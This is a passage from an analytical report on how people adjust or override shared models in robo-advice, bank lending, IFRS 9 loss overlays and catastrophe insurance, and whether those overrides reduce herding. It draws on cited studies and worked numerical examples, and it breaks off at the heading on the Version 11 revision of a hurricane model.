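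The adjustments made the predictions less accurate. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' summary on Oxford Law Blogs, adds that participants were less likely to change estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and changed them by less. If advisers did the same with a shared investment model, they might lower its valuation of a company it overvalued by 5% and leave alone its valuation of one it overvalued by 40%. Their logs would then show many overrides, but the errors most likely to hurt many clients at once would remain.

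The participants were students at a technical university and had no special knowledge of the people whose scores they predicted. The German bankers had professional experience and recorded their own view first, which may explain why their accuracy held up better. The two experiments had more similar results on uptake. In the student experiment, people used an algorithm more when they could adjust its estimates, and in the German one, customers followed its advice more when a banker had the final say. Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* also notes that people rely more on automated advice when they keep some control.

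Whether greater compliance destabilises a market depends on the advice. *Augmenting Investment Decisions with Robo-Advice*, published by the asset manager Amundi's research centre, studied employee savings plans in which investors could ignore the software's proposals. Investors who had the service stayed closer to their target portfolios. Suppose a client has $100, with 60% in shares as her target requires, and shares fall by 20%. She has $88 left, of which $48 is in shares, so returning to the target means buying $4.80 of shares. Clients who follow this advice buy together in a falling market, whereas the portfolio insurers of 1987 sold.

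### Keeping clients invested in a downturn

An adviser might therefore steady the market by keeping clients with such a plan when they want to abandon it. The best evidence comes from *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025), a study of a hybrid service in which an algorithm chose the portfolios and human advisers explained them and helped with matters such as tax. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023), identifies the service as Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services and gives the study period as January 2014 to March 2018.

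The service assigned new clients to whichever adviser was available, so good advisers could not choose the more loyal clients. Greig and colleagues scored each client's adviser by the share of that adviser's other clients who stayed with the service, then split the advisers at the median. After three years, 90.6% of clients whose advisers scored above the median were still enrolled, compared with 86.8% of the others. The difference was larger when clients had lost money.

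| Clients leaving per month, out of 10,000 | High-retention advisers | Low-retention advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Average return since joining was positive | 33 | 44 |
| Average return since joining was negative | 43 | 62 |

Losses were associated with 10 extra departures a month among clients of high-retention advisers and 18 among clients of low-retention advisers. The high-retention advisers seem to have kept clients mainly through contact before any losses. They spent 133 minutes a year with each client, against 115 for the others, and scheduled most of the extra meetings themselves. Clients of the low-retention advisers had more contact with them when markets were bad, but by then it was often too late to keep those clients.

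Greig and colleagues also fitted a model in which clients learn about the service from its returns. Clients of high-retention advisers started out as confident as if they had already seen about 20 years of returns, compared with about 12 years for other clients. If they update by Bayes' rule, the first group would give the next year's return a weight of 1/21 and the second group 1/13, so one bad year would change the first group's beliefs less. If many clients see the same loss, this kind of advice weakens their shared reaction to it.

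This is reasonable evidence that some advisers are better than others at keeping clients, but it does not show that human advisers prevent selling, because every client in the study had an adviser. Clients could also leave the service without selling their funds. When clients of low-retention advisers left the service, they were more likely to stay with the asset manager and run their own portfolios.

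The numbers are also small. Even if all the extra leavers had sold everything, losses would have led 0.18% of the low-retention advisers' clients to sell in a month, and 0.10% of the other advisers' clients. Both figures might have been much higher in a crash like that of 2008 or 2020, but the period included none. Greig works for Vanguard, which has an interest in showing that its advisers are worth paying for.

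The advisers had almost no influence on what clients held, so they did little to make portfolios more varied. When Greig and colleagues sorted investors into five groups by how their allocations to shares changed over time, 82% fell into one group. An adviser who persuades a nervous client to stay may prevent a bad sale, but also keeps that client exposed, like the other clients, to any error in the allocation rules.

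### Continuous advice and staggered reviews

Vanguard's advisers talked to clients while software managed the money. Kohli simulated what could happen if AI agents took over the conversations and acted on them immediately. In his artificial market of 20 large American shares, each agent forms a view, checks the client's risk and trades. Some agents cut a client's shares when volatility rises. For example, if a client has 60% in shares and a volatility limit of 12% a year, the agent halves the holding to 30% when estimated volatility rises to 24%. Other agents halve a client's shares after a 15% loss.

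Kohli measured extreme selling as the five-day price fall, caused by the agents' own trades, that is exceeded only 1% of the time. With 5% of the market under AI management, that fall was 1.41%. He compared this continuous system with an older kind of automated adviser that used the same market views but reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. Extreme selling was 1.47 to 1.90 times as large under the continuous system, depending on how much of the market used it.

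Staggering may account for only part of that difference. The older system also checked risk only at reviews, did not respond to clients' attention to the news, and ignored small departures from the target portfolio. The estimates are also imprecise. At a 5% market share, the ratio was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79. Kohli's tests of individual changes to the continuous system are therefore more informative.

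| Change to the continuous system | Effect on extreme selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers instead of one dominant provider | +0.2% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Limit on the agents' share of trading when they trade heavily | −35% |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% |
| The last three changes together | −63% |

The best remedy depended on the rule that caused the selling. When every agent had a volatility limit, varying the settings cut extreme selling by 65%, compared with 19% for slower trading. Slower trading cut it by 34% when every agent had a loss limit, while varying the settings made no clear difference. Kohli explains that all agents face the same rise in volatility however slowly they trade, but spreading out the large sales that a loss limit requires reduces the further losses that would trigger more sales.

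Having more model providers did help in one situation, when an error was confined to a single provider. A false pessimistic signal at a provider with 80% of clients lowered the market by 1.05%, but the same signal at one of ten equal providers lowered it by 0.19%. When every provider received the false signal, the number of providers made almost no difference.

Kohli also replayed real crashes with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 fall by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 with the three measures in place. In the slower decline of 2008, they sold early and started buying again before the bottom, and the final fall was slightly smaller than without them. Delay and variety therefore seem to matter most in fast crashes.

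Some of the benefit of delay comes from how Kohli built the market. In his main simulations, new buyers absorb 5% of any remaining selling each day, so slower sellers can rely on finding buyers. In October 1987, however, waiting over the weekend attracted more sellers. The three measures still reduced extreme selling by at least 59% when Kohli varied how quickly buyers return, along with other assumptions. But buyers returned in every version, and Kohli acknowledges that the model has no traders who sell ahead of the agents.

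The simulation supports friction and staggering, but it does not test human judgement. Its monthly reviews are scheduled dates on which software applies the same rules, and nobody doubts a volatility estimate, knows that a client is about to retire or refuses a trade.

Human advisers would also stagger their clients' decisions, because an adviser who sees each of 210 clients monthly meets only about ten a day. That protection could weaken in turbulent markets, when it is needed. In Kohli's model, the chance that a client talks to the agent rises from 10% after a day when prices barely move to 55% after a move three times the usual size. The low-retention advisers in Greig and colleagues' study also had more contact with clients in bad markets. If those conversations lead to trades, human advisers can bunch their clients' decisions too.

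## Bank lending: staff who overrule credit models

A loan officer may give a borrower more or less credit than the bank's model recommends, sometimes because the law entitles the applicant to a human review. Managers may also raise the models' total loss estimate for thousands of loans when they think it is too low. Experiments show that officers can improve decisions on single loans when they have information that the model lacks. Managers' adjustments are more likely than officers' to coincide across banks, because large banks operate in the same economy, use similar models and have the same supervisors.

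### Suppliers with a slider

In *Machine plus man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) ran a randomised experiment on overriding a credit model. The 428 lenders were suppliers that let customers pay later for goods, not banks. All used Credit2B, a service whose neural network scores each customer from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit limit. Every supplier saw the same score for the same customer, so this was a small-scale model monoculture.

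At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers received an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit. According to the 2019 draft, *Machine + Man*, the amount lent had previously differed from the recommended limit by an average of about 51%. After the change, that gap grew by 18 percentage points more for suppliers with the slider than for the others. Suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and did not lend noticeably more in total.

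Late payment then fell 13% more among customers of the suppliers with the slider. The improvement came mainly from private companies without social media accounts. For public companies, and for private ones with accounts, the suppliers with the slider did no better than the others. The model could probably learn enough about those companies from public sources, but a supplier might know from orders and phone calls that an obscure customer was doing well.

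Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, doubts that private information explains the results. The extra deviations were concentrated among newer customers, whom suppliers had had less time to learn about, and the slider may simply have made suppliers pay more attention to credit limits. Costello and colleagues had given a different explanation for the focus on newer customers in their 2019 draft, where they reported that suppliers said they do much of their checking when a relationship begins. The researchers can't tell from the data which explanation is right, because Credit2B did not save the slider settings and they had to infer them from the amounts lent. They also followed payments for only two months, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

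### Better decisions and more varied ones

Overrides can make lenders less alike without making them less accurate only if staff have useful private information. Random changes would also make lenders differ, but only by adding errors. Even accurate overrides do not prove that lenders have become less alike. If ten suppliers each learn that a customer has lost its largest contract and all halve its credit, every override is sensible, but all ten have made the same change.

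The best evidence on this point is in a footnote to the 2019 draft. When several suppliers with the slider dealt with the same customer, the standard deviation of their adjustments was more than three times the average adjustment. If that ratio held for every customer, the shared part of the adjustments would account for at most a tenth of their mean square (1/(1 + 3²)). This suggests their overrides were far from uniform. But some of the spread may reflect how much each customer bought, and the footnote gives no comparable figure for suppliers without the slider.

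Variety alone also does little to correct the model's own mistake. If the model recommends that ten suppliers each extend $100,000 of credit to a customer that is about to fail, they will lend $1 million in total. Independent adjustments with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $50,000 would make the suppliers' individual losses very different, but the total would still usually be within about $160,000 of $1 million. To reduce the total, suppliers must on average lend less than the model recommends, as the override-variance model at the start of this report also implies.

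Competition can push overrides in the wrong direction. When a customer had more suppliers than average, suppliers with the slider raised its credit more often than they cut it, and late payment got worse. They may have accepted the risk to win sales, since their orders grew faster than those of the other suppliers. Credit2B did not show suppliers what others had lent, so they were not imitating each other. But if ten suppliers each give the same customer $20,000 more credit to win its business, the customer will owe $200,000 more, and each supplier will see only its own share. Competition is the shared cause of these overrides, and they add up for the borrowers whose failure would hurt the most lenders.

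### When automated underwriting did better

In *The Impact of Automated Underwriting*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) compared loans approved by software alone with loans approved by human underwriters at a large American car lender. According to their 2021 presentation, the lender randomly assigned about 2 million applications to one or the other, which led to about 140,000 loans. The automated loans were 10.2% more profitable and 6.8% less likely to default. Software and human underwriters did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did worse as loans became riskier and more complex.

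Part of the difference came from an incentive that the underwriters shared. The lender had stricter rules for high-risk borrowers whose loan exceeded 125% of the car's value, or $25,000 for a $20,000 car. Car dealers could send an application to several lenders, so an underwriter who wanted to win the business had a reason to approve risky borrowers just below that threshold at a low interest rate, and human underwriters favoured such loans. Among loans just below the threshold, the default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower for automated loans than for those approved by humans.

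The underwriters were supposed to exercise judgement, but the same rule and the same wish to win business led them to the same risky loans. Their decisions were correlated through these common causes, so they didn't need to watch each other. Underwriters at another lender with a similar cutoff might well do the same, though the experiment covered only one company.

The two experiments are compatible because Costello and colleagues gave people more freedom to adjust a model's recommendation, whereas Jansen and colleagues replaced people altogether. The suppliers also dealt directly with their customers, while the car lender received applications through dealers and so had less private information to add.

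Other studies support this explanation. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied loan officers who used AI recommendations at a Chinese small-business lender. The officers added more profit when they used soft information, such as impressions of a borrower that are hard to record in a database, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. In another field experiment, which Tian Lu described to ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when encouraged to question AI advice. Neither result shows whether officers at different lenders would make the same corrections.

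### Car loans in the pandemic

Automation's advantage may depend on whether the future resembles the data used to build the model. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) compared automated and manual car loans at Nissan's and Volkswagen's American finance companies from 2018 to 2022. The chance that software alone would approve a loan jumped at certain credit scores, so similar borrowers just above and just below those scores more often had different kinds of underwriting.

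Khoei found no significant difference in defaults between automated and manual loans before the pandemic. Afterwards, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely to default within three years. Crossing one of the cutoffs raised the chance of automated approval by only about 8 points, so the method scales up a small difference in defaults to estimate the effect of full automation. The three-year estimate can therefore far exceed the 2.7% of all loans in the sample that defaulted within three years. This scaling makes the size of the effect less convincing than its direction.

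The human underwriters seem to have become more cautious. Compared with automated loans, their loans became smaller and shorter and covered less of the car's value. Khoei suggests that they discounted credit scores that were inflated because lenders had let struggling borrowers postpone payments. If so, underwriters at both companies tightened their terms at the same time and for the same good reason. A regulator who saw only the similar changes might have mistaken them for panic. But default rates don't measure how many reliable borrowers the underwriters turned away.

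### From a single loan to the whole loan book

A bank also uses models to estimate how much it will lose on all the loans it has already made. Banks in Britain, the European Union and many other countries do this under IFRS 9, an international accounting standard that took effect in 2018. It requires a bank to set money aside for expected losses before borrowers stop paying. For each group of loans, the basic calculation is

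amount owed × probability of default × share lost after a default.

For most loans, the bank counts only defaults expected in the next 12 months. If a borrower's credit risk has risen significantly since the loan began, the bank must count defaults expected over the loan's remaining life. Banks also average the result over several economic scenarios and discount future losses, but the following example omits both steps. Suppose a bank has £1 billion of loans and expects to lose 40% of any amount in default.

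| Group | Amount owed | Probability of default | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted over 12 months | £900 million | 1% | £3.6 million |
| Counted over the whole life | £100 million | 16% | £6.4 million |
| Total from the model | £1,000 million | | £10.0 million |

Managers now learn that energy prices, which the model does not include, will squeeze restaurants. They decide to count lifetime losses on £35 million of restaurant loans. This raises those loans' default probability from 1% to 16% and adds £2.1 million to the expected loss. The addition is a management overlay, a manual adjustment that a bank makes to the losses its models predict. It covers only 3.5% of the loans but raises the total expected loss by 21%. They could instead have raised the default probability for one industry or given more weight to a bad economic scenario, two other methods described in d-fine's *Novel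 Challenges from Novel Risks* (2026).

An overlay can also affect new lending. The extra £2.1 million reduces the bank's profit and therefore, ignoring tax, its capital. If the bank must have £1 of capital for every £10 of loans and has none to spare, it can lend £21 million less. One bank's overlay makes little difference to borrowers, but if all banks add overlays in the same quarter, credit may become scarce when businesses need it most. When banks later release the overlays, profits and capital rise again.

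### Overlays from the pandemic to 2026

Overlays were common before the pandemic. In an early letter published by UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, the regulator explained that banks used them to make up for incomplete models and data. Some banks relied on them more than others. The pandemic then weakened the usual link between the economy and loan defaults, because businesses closed by law while governments and lenders supported borrowers. Models built on earlier recessions included no data from comparable conditions.

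The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, reported in its 2021 letter to finance directors that overlays and similar adjustments had raised the losses predicted by banks' models by about 21% on average at June 2021. This average gives more weight to larger banks. The net adjustment was therefore large and upwards, but the size of adjustments may have varied widely between banks. For example, the average would be 21% if four equally large banks each added 21%, or if one added 84% and the other three added nothing.

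The PRA continued to find problems after the worst of the pandemic. In October 2022 it blamed the models' poor performance on an unfamiliar economic outlook and long-standing weaknesses in banks' methods. In its 2023 letter, the PRA said that banks should check whether their adjustments were complete, and noted that practice still varied. KPMG, which advises banks on these adjustments, says their use in Britain has fallen markedly since 2022, partly because of lower inflation and falling interest rates.

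The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, found that they behaved less uniformly than herding would suggest. In May 2023 its supervisors wrote that a significant minority of banks had not captured newly emerging risks. Some banks claimed that their existing models already did so, but those models dated from before 2018 and could not separate the effects on different industries. The ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) reviewed the same banks using figures for the end of 2023 and reported progress. According to KPMG's 2024 summary, however, many banks still set aside too little for new risks, or nothing extra at all.

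The timing also seems to have differed between Britain and the euro area. According to KPMG, British banks had been reducing their overlays since 2022, but the ECB had not yet seen a fall in overlays for emerging risks, according to an article published by GARP, an association of risk managers. The comparison is rough because the British figures cover all adjustments, while the ECB was concerned with a particular set of risks. Even so, it suggests that European banks did not all raise and release their overlays together.

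The underlying problem remained in 2025. The PRA said in that year's letter that current credit risks differed from those existing models were built to capture, according to A&O Shearman's summary, *UK PRA issues Dear CFO letter on IFRS 9 expected credit losses* (2025). Banks were partway through multi-year plans to improve or replace their models (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). The ECB has made the treatment of new risks in loan-loss estimates a priority for 2026 to 2028, and d-fine, a consultancy, expects the ECB's demands to become the market standard.

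These changes could make banks' estimates better but also more alike. The ECB expects banks to gradually move known risks from overlays into their models. A manager's judgement then becomes a rule that the model applies automatically every quarter. If banks build these rules to meet the same supervisory standard, they may all be prepared for energy price risk but miss the next new risk. The article published by GARP takes a more relaxed view of overlays, arguing that risk managers have always had to adapt to new risks. Continuing to rely partly on judgement could reduce herding, provided that managers at different banks reach their judgements separately.

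### Copying or a shared gap in the models

Banks may have similar overlays because they copied each other. Finance directors can read rivals' overlays in published accounts, and a director whose bank sets aside much less than the others will have to explain why if losses arrive. The large accounting firms could also spread similar practices, because each audits several banks. *IFRS 9 Banking Audit Methodology Application*, by Britain's audit regulator, the FRC, examined how the four largest firms check these adjustments, though it was not testing for herding. Concern for reputation could also explain why some euro-area banks did nothing, since a bank that leaves its model alone does not stand out while others do the same.

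The other explanation is that the banks' models shared a gap, which managers corrected for. Models built before 2018 did not account for a pandemic or a European energy crisis, so managers who looked carefully at their own loans would all have had reason to add to the predicted losses. This common-cause correlation would make the banking system safer. Supervisors were another common cause. In March 2020, as GlobalCapital reported, the PRA took steps to temper the effects of IFRS 9 on British banks, and it sent its later letters to all the major ones. A bank that enlarges its overlay after such a letter may be obeying its supervisor without paying attention to other banks.

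The public evidence better supports the shared gap as an explanation of why overlays went up, but it is much less useful for judging whether they were the right size or came in time. An overlay that is later released wasn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose the £2.1 million in the example covers a 20% chance of losing £10.5 million. In four cases out of five the loss never comes, and the bank releases the overlay and looks too cautious in hindsight. Every other bank with the same risk would release its overlay at about the same time, even if no manager had looked at another bank's accounts.

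Better evidence would compare each bank's adjustment with its own exposure. For example, two banks' models might each predict £10 million of losses, but one bank has £200 million of restaurant loans and the other has £50 million. If the models miss losses worth 2% of restaurant loans, the first bank should add £4 million and the second £1 million. If both add £2.1 million, it is more likely that one copied the other, although a common instruction from the supervisor could produce the same result.

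The timing of changes to overlays would help to separate those two possibilities. Banks that publish their accounts later can see what the early ones did. If they copy, their overlays should move towards the published figures after those figures appear, even when their own loans and the supervisor's instructions have not changed. To check this, researchers would need the later banks' drafts from before and after publication, with the reasons managers gave at the time. The gradual replacement of models offers another test. A bank whose new model includes energy prices should drop its energy overlay straight away, and one that waits until its rivals drop theirs is probably following them.

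As with other overrides, researchers would also need to compare eventual losses with the forecasts before and after each overlay. Better forecasts would not rule out copying, because a bank can copy a rival that happens to be right. Supervisors are best placed to collect these records. The PRA already receives annual auditors' reports on British banks and building societies with balance sheets above £50 billion, according to ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, but the PRA's 2025 letter does not identify individual banks.

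## Catastrophe models: underwriters who adjust a shared forecast

Banks mostly adjust their own loss models, but insurers that cover hurricanes and earthquakes often license the same model from an outside company. Their underwriters can raise, lower or ignore its estimates. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, insurers raised their estimates together, months before the new version of a leading model was ready. When the company behind that model made an even larger revision in 2011, insurers questioned it, delayed using it and reacted in different ways.

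### From a storm to a premium

A catastrophe model combines hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Hazard is a large set of simulated storms, each with a yearly probability and a map of wind speeds. Exposure is the list of insured buildings, with their locations, construction and insured values. Vulnerability is the damage that a given wind does to each type of building. Suppose a simulated storm brings 120 mph winds to a house insured for $300,000, and such winds typically cause damage worth 10% of the insured value of that type of house. The damage is $30,000, and the insurer pays $24,000 if the owner bears the first $6,000. The insurer's loss from that storm is the total it pays on all the houses.

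| Simulated storm | Chance in a year | Insurer's loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 10% | $20 million | $2.0 million |
| Strong | 2% | $150 million | $3.0 million |
| Severe | 0.4% | $600 million | $2.4 million |
| Extreme | 0.1% | $1,500 million | $1.5 million |

The last column adds up to $8.9 million, the average annual loss. The 1-in-200-year loss is the amount the insurer has a 0.5% chance of losing or exceeding in a year. Here it is $600 million, because the severe and extreme storms have a combined chance of 0.5% (ignoring years with two storms). More than half of the average comes from storms that strike at least once every 50 years, so the insurer can partly check the average against past claims. The 1-in-200-year loss is harder to check because it depends on storms that may never have happened.

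Building such a model takes scientists, engineers and a lot of claims data, but the vendor can then license it to many insurers at little extra cost. INET Oxford's *Preventing insurance industry bankruptcy cascade requires more diverse risk models* names only three significant vendors, RMS, AIR and EQECAT, and notes that many insurers use a single model. European capital rules also favour established vendors by limiting insurers to certified models. According to Leonard's *Blind Faith* (2015), the London underwriter Richard Trubshaw complained in 2007 that buyers, sellers and brokers sometimes all relied on one model with an 80% market share.

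People can adjust the results, or decide how to use them, at several points.

| Who | Use of the model | Room for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriter | Setting a policy's technical price | Adding a loading, or charging more or less than the technical price |
| Reinsurer | Pricing cover for an insurer's whole portfolio | Comparing several models and deciding how much to trust each |
| Rating agency | Testing whether an insurer could survive a disaster | Choosing the test and how soon to apply a new version |
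| Capital regulator | Setting minimum capital, often from a 1-in-200-year loss | Approving or rejecting the insurer's model |

The technical price is the premium that covers expected losses, costs and the required return if the insurer's model is right. If a house has an expected loss of $900 a year, and the insurer needs $300 for costs and $300 for its return, the technical price is $1,500. An underwriter who thinks the model understates storm surge might add a third to the expected loss, which raises the price to $1,800. This manual addition is called a loading. If a rival charges $1,400, she may have to charge less than she thinks the risk requires or lose the customer.

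Judgement near the bottom of the table is more likely to make insurers act alike, because a rating agency's decision affects every insurer it rates, while an underwriter's loading affects only her own insurer.

### What the Amlin-Oxford working party feared

Amlin, a London market insurer, worked with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on a three-year study of these risks. The main result was *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, a white paper by the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party, released in November 2015. Its 30 contributors were volunteers from universities and the industry, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015). Most worked for insurers and brokers, and others worked for RMS, AIR, Standard & Poor's and the Bank of England. They acknowledged that their experience leaned towards catastrophe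 modelling in London.

The working party divided the sources of risk into models, organisations and behaviour. Models can contain mistakes that many insurers share. If a building's construction is unknown, for example, a model may assume the local average, which can be wrong in the same way for a whole class of buildings. Models can also leave losses out. In 2011, floods closed factories in Thailand, which made a quarter of the world's hard drives. Catastrophe models did not include claims from manufacturers elsewhere that could not get parts, and Lloyd's of London put its share of the loss at £1.4 billion.

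The organisational risks come from rules and incentives that make sense for each insurer individually. A regulator may ask an insurer to justify its model to outsiders and to use it in important decisions. Both requirements encourage care, but they make a familiar model easier to defend than an unusual one. Managers also learn from consultants' surveys what their peers assume about extreme losses, and they gain little by choosing something different. This resembles the motive in Scharfstein and Stein's theory, in which a manager's career suffers more from being wrong alone than from being wrong with everyone else.

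The behavioural risks include anchoring on the model's figure and keeping quiet about a fault because a colleague could report it. The working party gave most attention to what it called autopilot. When software takes over a task, the person who used to do it becomes a supervisor and gets less practice. The working party compared this to Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disengaged and the crew could not work out what was wrong. Similarly, a chief underwriting officer might replace a quarterly report, in which an actuary explains the model's limits, with daily figures that nobody has time to question.

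MS Amlin's *Don't trust the autopilot* adds that underwriters see a personal risk in departing from the model, so even those who can still question it may not. The comparison with flying is limited, because a pilot who lands by hand finds out at once whether she did it well, while an underwriter who works for 40 years has about an 82% chance of never seeing a 1-in-200-year loss. Even before models existed, she could not have learned to price such a loss from experience. Relying on the model is more likely to erode her ability to notice a wrong address, a missing type of claim or an implausible assumption.

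One remedy is for underwriters to make their own estimate before they see the model's, as Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the Future of Humanity Institute suggested in *Amlin and Oxford Uni probe modelling risk*. The German bankers who rated loans before seeing an AI's ratings still disagreed with nearly a third of its recommendations.

### Biased error search

Biased error search means looking for faults mainly when one dislikes the result. *Biased error search as a risk of modelling in insurance* (Beckstead, Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) treated it as a separate problem before the white paper appeared. The final estimate can be wrong even if every correction is right, because mistakes in the other direction go unnoticed.

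Suppose five insurers run the same model on similar portfolios, and each should expect to lose $10 million a year. All of them have made data-entry mistakes. Competition is strong, so an estimate above $9 million would lose them business. Their underwriters look for mistakes only if the estimate is above $9 million, and then they find and correct only the ones that raised it.

| Insurer ($ million) | Mistakes that raise the estimate | Mistakes that lower it | First estimate | Final estimate |
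|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | −1.5 | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| B | +1.0 | −2.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| C | +3.0 | −1.0 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| D | +1.5 | −1.5 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| E | +0.5 | −2.0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Average | +1.6 | −1.6 | 10.0 | 8.7 |

The three underwriters who override their first estimates all correct real mistakes, and all lower the estimates. A manager who reviewed the overrides one at a time would approve all three. But the average estimate, which was exactly right at first, ends up 13% too low. The estimates also become more alike, although no underwriter copied another. A typical insurer's error hardly changes, from about $1.2 million to $1.3 million (root mean square), but the errors no longer cancel out across the market.

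Insurers can catch this by checking some results that look normal. Had it done this, Insurer E would have found the mistakes that made its estimate too low. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (Sandberg, 2015) argues that, in general, a system becomes biased when people have strong incentives to look for one kind of error and weak incentives to look for another. But the working party acknowledged that nobody knew how large the effect was in insurance.

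The market's preferred estimate can also change with recent losses. Rick Thomas, a reinsurance broker, argues in Insurance Day's *Are catastrophe models broken?* that nearly everyone in the market benefits from low estimates in quiet years, such as 2011 to 2017, but looks for reasons why the models are too optimistic after heavy losses. This shift would add to the price swings that follow disasters. Thomas's account is one broker's opinion, but it fits what happened after Katrina.

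### A scorecard for each insurer

The working party turned its concerns into a scorecard. An insurer scores itself from 0 (best) to 5 (worst) on ten factors, multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and divides by 5. The worst possible total is 100.

| Factor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Variety of models used | 14 |
| Variety of risks insured | 14 |
| Business in markets where prices fall far below the technical price | 14 |
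| Dependence on fewer than three suppliers or methods | 11 |
| Reports too frequent for anyone to question (autopilot) | 10 |
| Data less detailed than the model needs | 9 |
| Choosing models for reasons other than quality | 9 |
| Too little first-hand data | 7 |
| Too few checks on results that look normal | 7 |
| Weak controls and documentation | 5 |

In the white paper's fictional example, an insurer's score improves from 61.6 to 57.8 in a year. New vendors enter its market, which helps, but its business becomes more concentrated in a few risks.

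The score for variety of models uses normalised entropy,

−Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ / ln n,

where n is the number of models and xᵢ is the share of influence that each one has. The result is 1 if all models have equal influence and 0 if one model decides everything. With three models, one of them five times as influential as each of the others, it is 0.72, which earns a score of 3.

This measure is a poor guide to herding because it scores each insurer separately. Suppose ten insurers each rely on a different model, and the models' errors are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. Every insurer gets the worst score for variety, but the variance of their average error is only 0.1. If all ten instead give equal weight to the same three models, every insurer gets the best score. Each insurer is then safer, because its own error variance falls from 1 to 0.33. But the market as a whole is more fragile, because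 the variance of the average error rises from 0.1 to 0.33.

The measure also counts models without adjusting for correlation between their errors, although three models with closely correlated errors are little better than one. The working party knew about both problems. It recommended variety between insurers as well as within them, and warned that models fitted to the same historical data have correlated errors.

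The weights come from rounds of expert opinion, a computer simulation of the insurance market and a pilot experiment on underwriters' biases, because no record of past failures was large enough to calculate them from. The working party sensibly advised against using the scorecard to regulate or compare companies, because insurers would learn to game it. The white paper is more useful as a list of dangers to look for than as evidence of how often they occur.

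Its other remedies also rest mainly on judgement. Insurers could practise working without a model, as pilots practise manual landings. They could add up everything they insure in one area to see how much they could lose there, even if the model gives a disaster almost no chance. People could write down their views before a meeting, and managers could check randomly chosen results. Regulators could simulate a major flaw in a leading model and accept well-argued estimates that differ from the usual ones.

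The later study described by INET Oxford gives some support to the call for more models. Torsten Heinrich, Juan Sabuco and J. Doyne Farmer simulated a European catastrophe insurance market. When insurers used four risk models between them instead of one, the number of uninsured risks halved, 20% more insurers survived and the capital available for new business rose by 50%. The benefit presumably depends on the four models making different errors, but three or four real vendors using the same storm records may produce models with similar errors.

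### After Katrina: adjustments in one direction

Katrina struck in August 2005 and eventually cost insurers about $40 billion. That October, RMS asked four hurricane scientists in Bermuda to forecast activity over the next five years, according to *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010). RMS averaged their answers and replaced the long-term average of 0.63 major hurricanes striking the United States each year with 0.90, a 43% increase. In the example at the start of this section, raising every storm's chance by 43% would increase the average annual loss from $8.9 million to $12.7 million and turn the 1-in-200-year loss into roughly a 1-in-140-year loss.

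RMS announced in March 2006 that modelled losses would rise by 40% in Florida and along the Gulf Coast (Insurance Journal, *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent*, 2006). Every customer that used the new forecast was therefore relying on the judgement of four people. Two of the four later stopped supporting the estimates, and one of them, Jim Elsner, told St. John that the group had been improvising. RMS replied that all four had been asked to review and approve its public account of their work (Digital Insurance, *RMS reacts to charges of faulty cat models*).

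St. John found that insurers and reinsurers used figures from RMS's promotional material to raise their own estimates by 30% to 40% about six months before the finished software came out in May 2006. Allstate added 41% to the losses from its long-term model when it asked Florida for a 22% rate increase. By January 2006, at least half a dozen reinsurers were using the new numbers in their prices.

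The rating agency A.M. Best gave them a strong reason to do so. In December 2005 it decided to test whether insurers could survive two 1-in-100-year hurricanes in a row, as calculated with the five-year forecast. RMS estimated that the industry would need another $82 billion to pass. AIR's chief executive, Karen Clark, urged A.M. Best to reconsider. AIR eventually produced a five-year version too, though it told clients that only its long-term model was credible.

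Most of this was common-cause correlation, because the insurers had suffered the same disaster, read the same RMS figures and faced the same test. Imitation may also have contributed, since reinsurers discussed their pricing on public earnings calls, but its effect cannot be separated from the other causes on the available evidence. If underwriters had followed the software without adjusting it, the new forecast would have reached prices in May. Their manual adjustments brought the change forward without making it more varied.

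One group of reviewers did object to RMS choosing so few scientists. They were experts for the state commission that must approve any catastrophe model insurers use to set rates in Florida. RMS withdrew the model in 2007 after learning that they planned to reject it, but the new estimates still raised the cost of reinsurance, which affected homeowners' premiums. An independent reviewer can therefore have little effect if the estimates it objects to still affect prices by another route.

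In 2008 a new panel lowered the forecast from 0.90 to 0.80, which reversed more than a third of the earlier increase. A broker told St. John that many companies left the reduction out of their underwriting the next year, although they had adopted the increase quickly. This looks like biased error search in reverse, with insurers accepting the higher figure and doubting the lower one. Timing may explain part of it, because RMS sent clients the new numbers in April 2009, too late for many of that year's reinsurance contracts.

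The model had predicted at least 11 hurricane landfalls in the United States from 2006 to 2010, and there were four. RMS said that one quiet period does not disprove a forecast. But if storms arrived independently and averaged 11 every five years, only about 1.5% of five-year periods would have four or fewer. Storms tend to cluster, which makes quiet periods more likely than that, but the result still counts against the forecast. It does not show that the long-term average was right, or that insurers should have kept their pre-Katrina prices.

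### Version 11: a larger change and a slower response

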